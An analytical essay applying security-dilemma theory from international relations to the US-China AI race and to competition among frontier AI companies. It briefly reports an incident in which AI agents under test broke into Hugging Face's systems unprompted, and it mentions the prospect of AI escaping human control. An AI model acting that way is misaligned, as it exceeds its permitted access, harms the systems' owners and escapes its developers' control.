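# Security dilemmas in AI development races, and whether central coercion can halt them

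## What a security dilemma is

A security dilemma arises when the measures one party takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond. Political scientists developed the idea to explain relations between states. For example, a government that fears attack buys weapons. Its neighbour cannot be sure what the weapons are for and buys some too, so the first government now faces a better-armed neighbour. Both have spent money, possibly without becoming any safer, even though neither initially wanted anything that belonged to the other.

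The same reasoning now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where the parties are governments and the companies that build the most advanced systems. In these arguments, the frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, and also the ability to build them. Building a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models and often count in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop it.

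A race here is a competition in which each side speeds up or cuts precautions because it fears the other will finish first. Threats that deter a competitor motivated by greed can make a frightened one speed up, so anyone who hopes to halt a race by force needs to know what drives it.

### Anarchy, uncertainty and fear

The term comes from Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He saw a world split into two blocs armed with atomic bombs as the extreme form of a very old predicament. Wherever groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each has to worry that another will attack, dominate or destroy it. Each therefore gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others feel less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins. Scholars call the underlying condition anarchy,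 which means only that no authority stands above the players. Anarchy in this sense can be peaceful for long stretches.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the idea into a theory. He defines the dilemma as the fact that many of the things a state does to become more secure make other states less secure. People living under a government can put bars on their windows or move to a safer street without making others less safe, but states have fewer such options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built up its own fleet before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon, because a German victory at sea would open England to invasion, while no British victory at sea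 would bring an army closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this argument half correct. The German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but the British often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British navy.

Good intentions do not remove the dilemma, partly because no government can bind its successors. A neighbour that is content today may have new leaders and new ambitions in ten years, and it will still have the weapons. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, add two reasons why governments cannot be sure even of a neighbour's present intentions. The first is that weapons are ambiguous. The administration of George W. Bush defended its missile shield as protection against a limited attack by states such as Iran or North Korea, and critics replied that America could also use a shield together with its own missiles in a disarming strike.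 The second is that leaders cannot fully know what their counterparts are thinking. The historian Herbert Butterfield, who described the dilemma at about the same time as Herz, emphasised this second reason. Leaders know that their own motives are peaceful, so they struggle to imagine that anyone could honestly be afraid of them.

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints, shows how seeking protection can lead to competition. Britain and Russia were both considering railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, the author reasoned, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, Britain would spend a good deal of money for no gain, but that was still better than letting Russia build alone, so the author favored building. He never mentioned the possibility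 that neither side would build.

The more a party stands to lose by holding back when the other does not, the more strongly fear drives it to act. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an adversary had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers all around it and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics, which threatened them in turn. In the later American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got there first. Their disagreement about how much the United States could safely lose was enough to lead one camp to favour waiting and the other racing.

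### Offence, defence and four situations

Anarchy among states is constant, but arms races and wars come and go. Jervis explains this variation largely by two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. He divides it into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow.

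The question about money bears mostly on arms races. In Jervis's account, when defence has the advantage, each reaction is smaller than the increase that provoked it, so the two sides reach a stable level. Suppose, with invented figures, that fifty cents of defence cancels a dollar of offence. If one side spends $100, the other responds with $50, the first then adds $25, and their combined spending levels off at $200. If cancelling a dollar takes $1.20 instead, the responses grow to $120, $144, $173 and so on, until the money runs out or a political decision stops them.

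Whether moving first brings an advantage matters in a crisis. In 1914 the armies of Europe believed that whoever moved first could push deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each knew that the other believed it too. Their navies began the war by preparing to defend themselves, because submarines, mines and coastal guns made it hopeless to attack a fleet in harbour. Nuclear weapons complicate the distinction between offence and defence, since no defence against them works. But an attacker can expect destruction in return, which Jervis thinks has much the same effect as a strong defence. Neither side gains by going first, and each can keep enough weapons for retaliation without matching every purchase by the other.

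The other variable is whether other states can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. A line of forts with fixed guns and a small garrison does not threaten other states. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours did, which made an invasion in either direction harder to supply. Most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover its troops. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. One of the few things most of them agreed on was that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

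When states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, those that are content with what they have can recognise one another. They also get a warning when another state starts to buy offensive weapons, and a ban on those weapons is an obvious treaty to sign. The two variables together produce four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: contented states must act like aggressors | A dilemma, but a milder one: both sides may be able to feel safe at once |
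| **Offensive and defensive measures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can pay; arming gives warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis writes that no case completely fits the doubly dangerous situation, but that Europe before 1914 comes close, with its arms races and rush to mobilise. He places most of history in the milder situation, where defence is stronger but offensive and defensive arms look alike. Fortresses made attack difficult, but the armies and mobile guns that supported them could also be used to invade a neighbour.

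Jervis illustrates the remaining two with nuclear powers that keep their missiles in submarines. Submarine missiles are poor weapons for destroying other submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. If neither side can find the other's submarines, the situation is doubly stable. If techniques for hunting submarines become very good, attack gains the advantage. A state could still show that it had no plans to strike by not building submarine hunters, but Jervis doubts that this restraint would last, because a government that knows it would never attack is likely to think its submarine-hunting programme cannot frighten anyone.

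He also claims that Europe could have lived in the doubly stable world in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood what trenches and machine guns would do. This is hard to reconcile with his remark, a few pages earlier, that for most of the period from 1871 to 1914 nobody could have sorted Europe's weapons and strategies into offensive and defensive ones. His point about belief is more convincing, because the generals of 1914 acted on the belief that offense had the advantage when in fact defense did. With a technology still being developed, such as advanced AI, governments have to rely mostly on their beliefs about the balance between offense and defense.

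Scholars still dispute how much the two variables explain. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, records the political scientist James Fearon's objection that the frequency of war over long historical periods runs against the theory's predictions. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If he is right, better defenses or clearer signals will rarely reassure a rival, and a lasting remedy would have to change anarchy itself. In Jervis's view, governments have more options because geography, technology and treaties can all weaken the dilemma even under anarchy.

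### Spirals and deterrence

The same author's book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, published two years before the article on cooperation, sets out two opposed accounts of how wars begin. In teaching notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls them the spiral model and the deterrence model and points out that they are similar in form. In both, a government adopts a policy, wrongly expecting the other side to comply.

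In the spiral model, toughness is the mistaken policy. One government arms or makes threats to be safe. Its rival, which had no hostile intentions, becomes afraid and arms too, and the first government takes this reaction as proof of hostility. Jervis illustrates this reading with a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. A senator compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Both arguments assume that the Soviet government would feel threatened only if it planned aggression.

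In the deterrence model, the mistake is being too conciliatory. When a government makes concessions to a rival that wants more than it has, the rival concludes that nobody will resist and keeps asking for more, until there is a war that early firmness might have prevented. Britain in the 1930s is the standard case, and there awareness of the security dilemma did harm. The British were inclined to see Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with the status quo, but Hitler's Germany was not, and Jervis writes that the policy "helped destroy Europe".

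The same policy can be right in one model and wrong in the other because a threat makes it riskier to move against the party that issues it, but also raises the fear that this party will attack. A government seeking gain attends mainly to the risk and may stay where it is, while a government that was arming out of fear now has one more reason to arm. Concessions reduce both the fear and the risk, so they calm a frightened rival but tempt a greedy one. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that the standard prescription against a greedy state is to deter it, whereas the solution for an insecure one is "not so simple".

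Booth and Wheeler describe the security dilemma as two choices a government must make before it knows what kind of rival it faces. It must first judge whether the other side's preparations are for protection or attack (the dilemma of interpretation), and then decide whether to answer with deterrence or reassurance (the dilemma of response). Misplaced suspicion can create hostility that nobody intended, while misplaced trust leaves a state open to coercion. A security dilemma can, but need not, leave all parties less safe even though they wanted only safety. Booth and Wheeler call that result the security paradox.

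Glaser found two gaps in Jervis's account of the spiral. Jervis explains why a build-up brings a state less safety than it hoped for once its rival reacts, but not why the state should end up less safe than before it began. He also leaves it unclear why suspicion should grow. If a rival's weapons reveal nothing about its motives, a sensible observer's opinion of that rival should not change. Andrew Kydd, who modeled the spiral using game theory, supplied an answer that Glaser takes up. Suppose A arms. If B thinks A may already know that B is harmless, fear becomes a less likely explanation for A's weapons and greed a more likely one. B grows more suspicious even without being certain that A feels safe, so a spiral can occur even between governments that reason well.

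Other teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish conflicts driven by misperception from tragic ones, which stem from security competition itself. Better information may end a spiral of the first kind, but the second kind can continue because even a neighbour whose intentions are perfectly understood may change them later.

### Telling a dilemma from other conflicts

Rivalry over gain can look like a security dilemma. Two states that want the same province will arm, watch each other and fight, and reassurance will not help, because each is right about what the other wants. Glaser calls states "greedy" if they want to expand for reasons other than security. He avoids "expansionist" and "aggressive" because those words don't specify the motive. A state may also seize territory out of fear. Jervis, for example, attributed Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia partly to its wish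 to secure supplies in wartime. A greedy state may also want security. Shiping Tang's 2009 definition, which combines those of Butterfield, Herz and Jervis, also depends on intentions. Tang argues that all states want power, but malign states seek it by threatening others on purpose, and a true security dilemma exists only between states that don't threaten others on purpose.

A commercial race arises from competition for sales, since the first company to reach the market may take most of them. The losers suffer and sometimes go out of business, but all the competitors are subject to courts and police, and a rival's better product does not endanger anyone's life. Such a race could become a security dilemma only when the companies believe that a rival's success would itself be dangerous and that no government will prevent it.

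The third case is conflict with a known aggressor. Booth and Wheeler say that once leaders have concluded that another state is a definite threat, they face a "strategic challenge" rather than a dilemma, though their conclusion may be wrong. Randall Schweller holds that no security dilemma exists when a greedy state is present, but Glaser disagrees. Their disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because governments seldom know whether a greedy state is present.

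Four questions separate the true cases from the rest:

1. Do the parties lack any authority above them that could protect each from the others?
2. Would each party hold back if it were confident that the others would do the same?
3. Does a step that one party takes for its own safety really make the others less safe?
4. Do the others respond because they cannot tell whether the step is protective, and would they have acted differently without it?

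A situation is a security dilemma only if it meets four conditions. First, the parties have no common authority, since one may be able to settle the matter by making and enforcing rules. Second, a party would stop if everyone else did. If it would continue, it is seeking gain, whatever it says about safety. Third, the step it takes harms the others. If the step harms nobody and the others respond anyway, they have misread it, and better information might be enough to calm them. Fourth, the others are building because of that step. If they would have built the same thing regardless, the two programmes are only running in parallel.

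The question about holding back is the hardest to answer from outside, because a greedy party has every reason to claim that it is only afraid. How a party responds to an offer of verifiable restraint is better evidence than what it says. Motives can also be mixed. Historians have long asked whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to protect the position it already had. Jervis thinks the question is partly misleading, because attacking seemed to offer such an advantage that war looked like the best way to do both. A guarantee of Germany's safety would have addressed its fear but not its ambition.

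## How defensive steps by the United States and China feed a race

The United States and China easily meet the first condition for a security dilemma, because no higher authority can protect either from the other. It is harder to judge whether they meet the other three conditions: that each government would hold back if it trusted the other to do so, that the steps each takes for its own safety harm the other, and that the other would have acted differently without those steps.

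### Why AI makes the dilemma worse

A frontier model has so many uses that other states can hardly tell whether its owner means to attack or to defend. The ability to tell the two apart is one of Jervis's two variables. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. A model with that skill can help a bank find and repair flaws in its software, and it can help an intruder find the same flaws and break in. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI nearly indistinguishable. A government that watches a foreign company train a better model therefore learns little about what anyone will do with it. Even the developer sometimes does not know what its model will do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems,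 though nobody had asked them to.

Capability is also hard to measure. During the Cold War each side could count the other's missiles and planes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI cannot be counted this way, and that assessments of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. Counting chips helps only a little. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, and charged about 4% of OpenAI's price for access. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that estimates of how many advanced chips DeepSeek had obtained varied widely.

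The balance between offence and defence is less clear. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could locate a rival's missile submarines or help to design new biological weapons, which would favour an attacker. James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm a nuclear power. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, add that many of China's nuclear systems are not on any network that an AI could attack. Nobody can settle the question yet, so governments have to act on their beliefs. An official has a strong reason to hurry if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate even nuclear-armed rivals.

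### Chip controls as action and reaction

In October 2022 the US government barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. The officials who adopted the policy saw it as a form of protection. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, traces the policy to people who wanted to govern AI by limiting access to compute. They worried at first about misuse by anyone, but later focused on China, which they feared would misuse advanced AI or reach AGI first and exploit the advantage.

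The American export controls protected the United States by weakening China. According to Rhodium Group, officials aimed to deny China high-end chips and to cripple its ability to produce substitutes. The rules forced American toolmakers to withdraw their engineers immediately from China's advanced production lines. Chinese companies responded by learning to work without American help. SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, made advanced chips for the electronics company Huawei on older equipment, using a slower process that ruins more of them. The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported in early 2025 that the share of usable AI chips from SMIC's line had risen from 20% to 40% in about a year.

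The US government kept adding restrictions as companies adapted. The first round covered the American company Nvidia's H100 chip, and a second in October 2023 added the H800. In December 2024 the government restricted exports of the fast memory that Huawei's AI chips needed, but the press had reported the plan six months earlier, so Huawei had time to stockpile it. In April 2025 the government banned the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier rules. By May, China's retaliation included bans on critical minerals and rare earths, which Triolo expected to stop production at some electric vehicle makers.

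DeepSeek released R1 one week after the US government published a plan to license AI chips worldwide. DeepSeek had found ways to get more out of a limited supply of chips, and Phenomenal World (2025) judged the restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But DeepSeek itself named the chip shortage as a significant obstacle, so the controls were also doing what officials intended. Soon after the release, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". His reasoning may have been sound, but a spiral continues in this way when one side adapts to a restriction and the other treats the adaptation as a reason for more restrictions.

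The US government has since loosened the controls more than once. Rendall and colleagues note that it allowed Nvidia to ship the H200, a highly capable chip, to China under certain conditions, and they take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to race. Chinese suspicion has lasted despite these concessions, although one would expect them to calm a response driven by fear. In August 2025, analysts at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) reported that the Chinese government had summoned Nvidia over an alleged capability in its chips, which the company denied having built. They expected China to bar the chips from government and defence purchases and to push harder for self-sufficiency. They also saw the summons as a bargaining move in negotiations with Washington. A buyer that has lost access to three successive chips in under three years has good reason to develop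 its own, even when a fourth is on offer. Jervis made a similar point about governments that cannot bind their successors.

The chip controls clearly meet the condition that one party's step harms the other. Unlike the British navy in Jervis's example, though, they work only if they hold the other side back. Fear may still motivate them, but Beijing can feel threatened without misreading anything. American officials did not misjudge the response either. Rhodium Group describes greater Chinese self-reliance as a drawback that US policymakers had implicitly accepted. Better information alone would therefore do little to end this exchange.

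There is weaker evidence that China would have acted differently without the controls. In 2017, five years before the first round, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The controls cannot explain that ambition, but they better explain why China became so determined to make its own chips.

### The search for a larger lead

The chip controls also figure in an argument for slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that AI companies slow, but not halt, the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of agents can do against their developer's wishes. He wants independent evaluators inside each frontier company, then an agreement among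 companies in democratic countries to limit their rate of progress, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

In a passage that GovAI researcher Zilan Qian quotes in a reply on the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. If American companies were, hypothetically, eight months ahead, they could give up six months for safety work and still lead by two, but giving up ten would put them two months behind. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

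Jervis's example of Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which was safe enough to wait, offers some support for this argument. Amodei hopes to create a similar margin of safety for AI. His company, Anthropic, has made the same case to the US government. Testifying to the Senate on its behalf, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a paper on what AI leadership might look like in 2028, Anthropic wrote that the main task for democracies was to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies to sell models, so it would gain commercially from the policy it recommends.

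Qian objects that nobody can say how large the lead would have to be. On a visit to Washington, several people told Qian that stricter export controls would make them more comfortable with slowing down. Qian asked how far ahead was far enough, and no one had a clear answer. Judging by the policies they favoured, they simply thought a larger lead was better. Qian also doubts that evidence would reassure them. Chinese models have consistently been months behind American ones on benchmarks, yet people in Washington keep saying China is about to catch up, usually citing something other than its models.

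Qian finds several of these supposed advantages weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. The claim that China is winning back its scientists is also weak, since of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. As for data, Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same Western material. Qian concludes that people often mistake China's stated ambitions for achievements. If so, a larger measured lead would not make them feel much safer, and they could keep arguing indefinitely for getting ahead before slowing down.

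President Trump's reaction to Amodei's proposal fits Qian's prediction. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposed slowing down because the United States was ahead of China and must not lose that position. Amodei reasons that a country can use its lead to make time for safety, but Trump treated the lead as a reason not to slow down. A larger lead might have changed his mind, but nothing he said suggests how large it would have to be. Supporters of the strategy could make it easier to test by stating in advance how large a lead they would need before slowing down, and how they would measure it.

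Amodei hopes slowing down might provide an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If China is only months behind, democracies cannot take that much time alone without falling behind. They would need China to slow down as well, and the measures that widen the lead give China less reason to agree. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States did gain the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Jervis's account suggests that waiting would then be riskier for China, which would have more reason to hurry.

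### How protection leads to secrecy

The measures that protect an AI project from theft also hide it from the other side. A company that fears theft limits access to its models, and foreign governments then know less about what it has built. If they assume the worst, they may speed up their own work or spy more, which gives the company more reason to limit access. The US plan of January 2025 to license chips worldwide also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of advanced models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based. It had reason for concern, since, as Arbel and Tokson recount, it has documented distillation campaigns in which three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

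Triolo worries that leading American companies and the US government are developing AI increasingly in secret. If companies stop releasing their most advanced models, other governments, including allies, will find it harder to judge how close anyone is to AGI. He considers the resulting risk of misunderstanding and escalation the primary danger in AI development. For example, if Beijing came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan in ways it would not otherwise have considered.

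Openness can also make a state less secure, as Katzke and Futerman explain, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An arms control agreement needs enough inspection for each side to trust that the other is complying, but inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side attack. If inspection would expose too much, a state may prefer an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and they think it is the main reason arms control is so rare.

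In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two properties of a technology that affect how severe the trade-off is. The first is whether an inspector can tell military uses from civilian ones, because uses that look alike require closer inspection. The second is how widely a state uses the technology across its army and economy, because wider use means that an inspection exposes more secrets. AI is difficult in both respects. To check what a data centre is doing, an inspector might have to look at the programs on its chips, some of which could belong to the armed forces or to private companies. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

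Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about an agreement that covers only superintelligence. They think a project to build it would need data centres so large that other states could observe them from outside without learning any new secrets. Because nobody would yet be using superintelligence, inspectors would not have to search the rest of the economy, and states could keep the computers used for training separate from those used by their armed forces. They acknowledge that this would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less compute. Commercial AI also complicates monitoring, because companies train the general-purpose models they sell in very large data centres too. Observers may be able to tell from a building's size that someone is training a powerful model, but not how far the developer intends to go.

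### Whether there is a race at all

Arbel and Tokson argue that the United States and China are not in an AI race, because a race has a finish line, as the race to the Moon did, while military AI capabilities keep accumulating with no point at which anyone has won. The only way to win permanently would be to use a temporary advantage to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. They think politicians who talk about winning should say openly if this is what they mean.

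Arbel and Tokson argue that racing ahead often helps the competitor. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. The release still showed other developers that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Ideas spread through published papers, distillation, staff who change jobs, and theft. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but Arbel and Tokson attribute them to manufacturing skill and capital that are hard to copy.

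Self-improving AI might be an exception, because the first country to have it could pull ahead faster and faster. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, since returns from technological development usually diminish and hardware and electricity would still limit progress. Four months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Even so, a lead might not last, because China might speed up as well if knowledge continues to leak.

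These arguments show that a lead may be worth less than many officials suppose, but governments can still speed up out of fear of losing, even if nobody can finally win. Arbel and Tokson write that talk of a race "manufactures" a security dilemma, in which every round of investment provides new evidence that the competition is real. Triolo likewise describes the race to AGI as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully share human goals.

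Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Much of the article is based on a paper its writer published in April 2026 with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two other colleagues. Elsewhere, Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and world dominance. Companies that want light regulation have a reason to repeat that story, so the claim about China should be checked, but their interest does not make it false.

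### What China appears to want

Rendall and colleagues examine that claim and find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Nor do they find that China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there before the United States. When DeepSeek released R1, it let anyone download the weights and described in detail how it had trained the model. A government determined to reach superintelligence alone would have had good reason to prevent that. In February 2025 China also presented a network of AI safety organisations at a summit in Paris that Triolo attended.

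A secret Chinese programme would not appear in public statements, although Katzke and Futerman argue that one of the necessary size would be very hard to hide. China may be holding back because it has too few chips, in which case its restraint might end when its supply improves. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence. They warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea that there is a race becomes widely accepted.

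Those who favour a hard line think fear is not China's main motive. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the countries that develop AI will shape the rules for it, and Amodei has warned against leaving the technology to authoritarian powers. Vice President JD Vance has said that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. If they are right, China would use a lead to dominate others even if it felt perfectly safe, and American restraint would encourage it to try. The chip controls would then be sensible deterrence, and the main danger would be relaxing them too soon.

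China's plan for 2030, its support for chipmakers and the distillation campaigns show that it wants to be strong in AI, but they are weaker evidence of its motives. A government that feared American power would also want its own chips, and a company that was behind might copy its competitors for commercial reasons. According to Arbel and Tokson, Meta reportedly set up special teams to work out DeepSeek's methods after R1 appeared. Triolo says that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no links to its military. China's political system is a reason for caution about how the country would use a lead, but it does not establish that China would keep racing if the United States verifiably stopped.

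American statements are open to the same suspicion. The AI Action Plan makes global dominance in AI the country's primary goal, and Katzke and Futerman quote an earlier essay in which Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They argue that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. Many of the Americans who use it may want only to be safe, but Chinese officials cannot be sure of that, so they have to plan for the possibility that the Americans mean it literally.

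## How the same pressure works between AI companies

The people who run AI companies often expect somebody to build very powerful AI whatever they do, and they would rather not leave it to somebody less careful. The British officer of 1903 reasoned similarly when he wanted a railway to Seistan because Russia might otherwise build one alone. Company leaders reason this way even though their companies do not fear invasion and the leading American ones answer to the same courts.

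### Why people who fear AI build it

Several groups can build powerful AI, so no single group can prevent its development by staying out. Its danger depends on how developers build it, so careful people should be among them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that reasoning of this kind led to the founding of Anthropic. He hoped the overall risk from AI, including the risk from other companies' models, would be lower with Anthropic than without it.

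OpenAI gave a related reason in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to deal with AGI's impact on society, so it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities.

The motive in both cases is protective, but acting on it adds a competitor. A company at the cutting edge has to hire researchers, buy chips and sell models to pay for them, which leaves the companies already there with less time and fewer customers. Any company can make the same argument, since founders can generally be expected to think they are the careful ones. An established company that thinks the same of itself may see the newcomer as the careless developer it was worried about.

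Amodei's answer is what he calls a race to the top, in which a company shows that careful practices are workable and lets the market push others to copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into both the race for safety and the race for superintelligence. This does more harm than good if even the best safety practices are inadequate, as thezvi believes. Amodei says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

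There is some evidence for the race to the top. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. But nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, so how much the company has sped it up remains a matter of judgement.

The belief that everyone else is less careful can also become outdated. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a column about Chinese developers, Thorbecke (2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases up to September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its latest model that includes independent evaluations, and DeepSeek has paid an outside party to assess whether one of its systems could escape human control. Thorbecke attributes the change to pressure within China as well as debate abroad, so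 the example set by American companies can explain only part of it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI also worried in the Charter that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

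This promise covers only the easiest case, because OpenAI agreed to step aside only for a rival it considered safe, the kind a company has the least reason to fear. It remained free to race against a rival it considered careless. OpenAI would also have to judge the rival's values and chances of success, probably while the rival kept its best work secret. And if several companies are only months apart, they may all meet the condition for stepping aside at about the same time, and the promise includes no rule for deciding which of them should stop.

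OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholder earnings, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since moved away from both ideas. The principles it published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit. No rival publicly triggered the clause, so nobody knows whether OpenAI would have kept its promise.

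### Fear and profit in the same company

Companies fit the four conditions for a security dilemma less closely than states do, because a government can restrain them. Anthropic complains that the US government has been slow to act, and the US government has no authority over developers in China. Between American companies, the condition that no authority protects them holds only while the government does not intervene.

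Several AI companies say they would slow down if they trusted the others to do the same. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals. Amodei calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Only the reason about authoritarian states would disappear if everyone stopped. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes that he would not. If so, the companies may face a dilemma over how fast to go, but some would keep building even if they trusted everyone else to stop.

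Some of the steps a company takes to protect itself make others less safe. Training faster does, because rivals must then choose between cutting their own safety work and falling behind. If the fears about loss of control are justified, it also exposes them to the consequences of another company's accident. Releasing a model earlier has a similar effect, because it takes customers from rivals and can show them that a method works, as OpenAI's first reasoning model did.

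Securing a model's weights threatens only rivals that planned to steal them. It helps the others, since a thief would become another competitor, possibly one without safeguards. Between states, the same measure can cause alarm by hiding progress, but companies can reduce that problem by letting outsiders check their work. A company also poses no threat to rivals when it tests its models for safety or publishes research for others to use.

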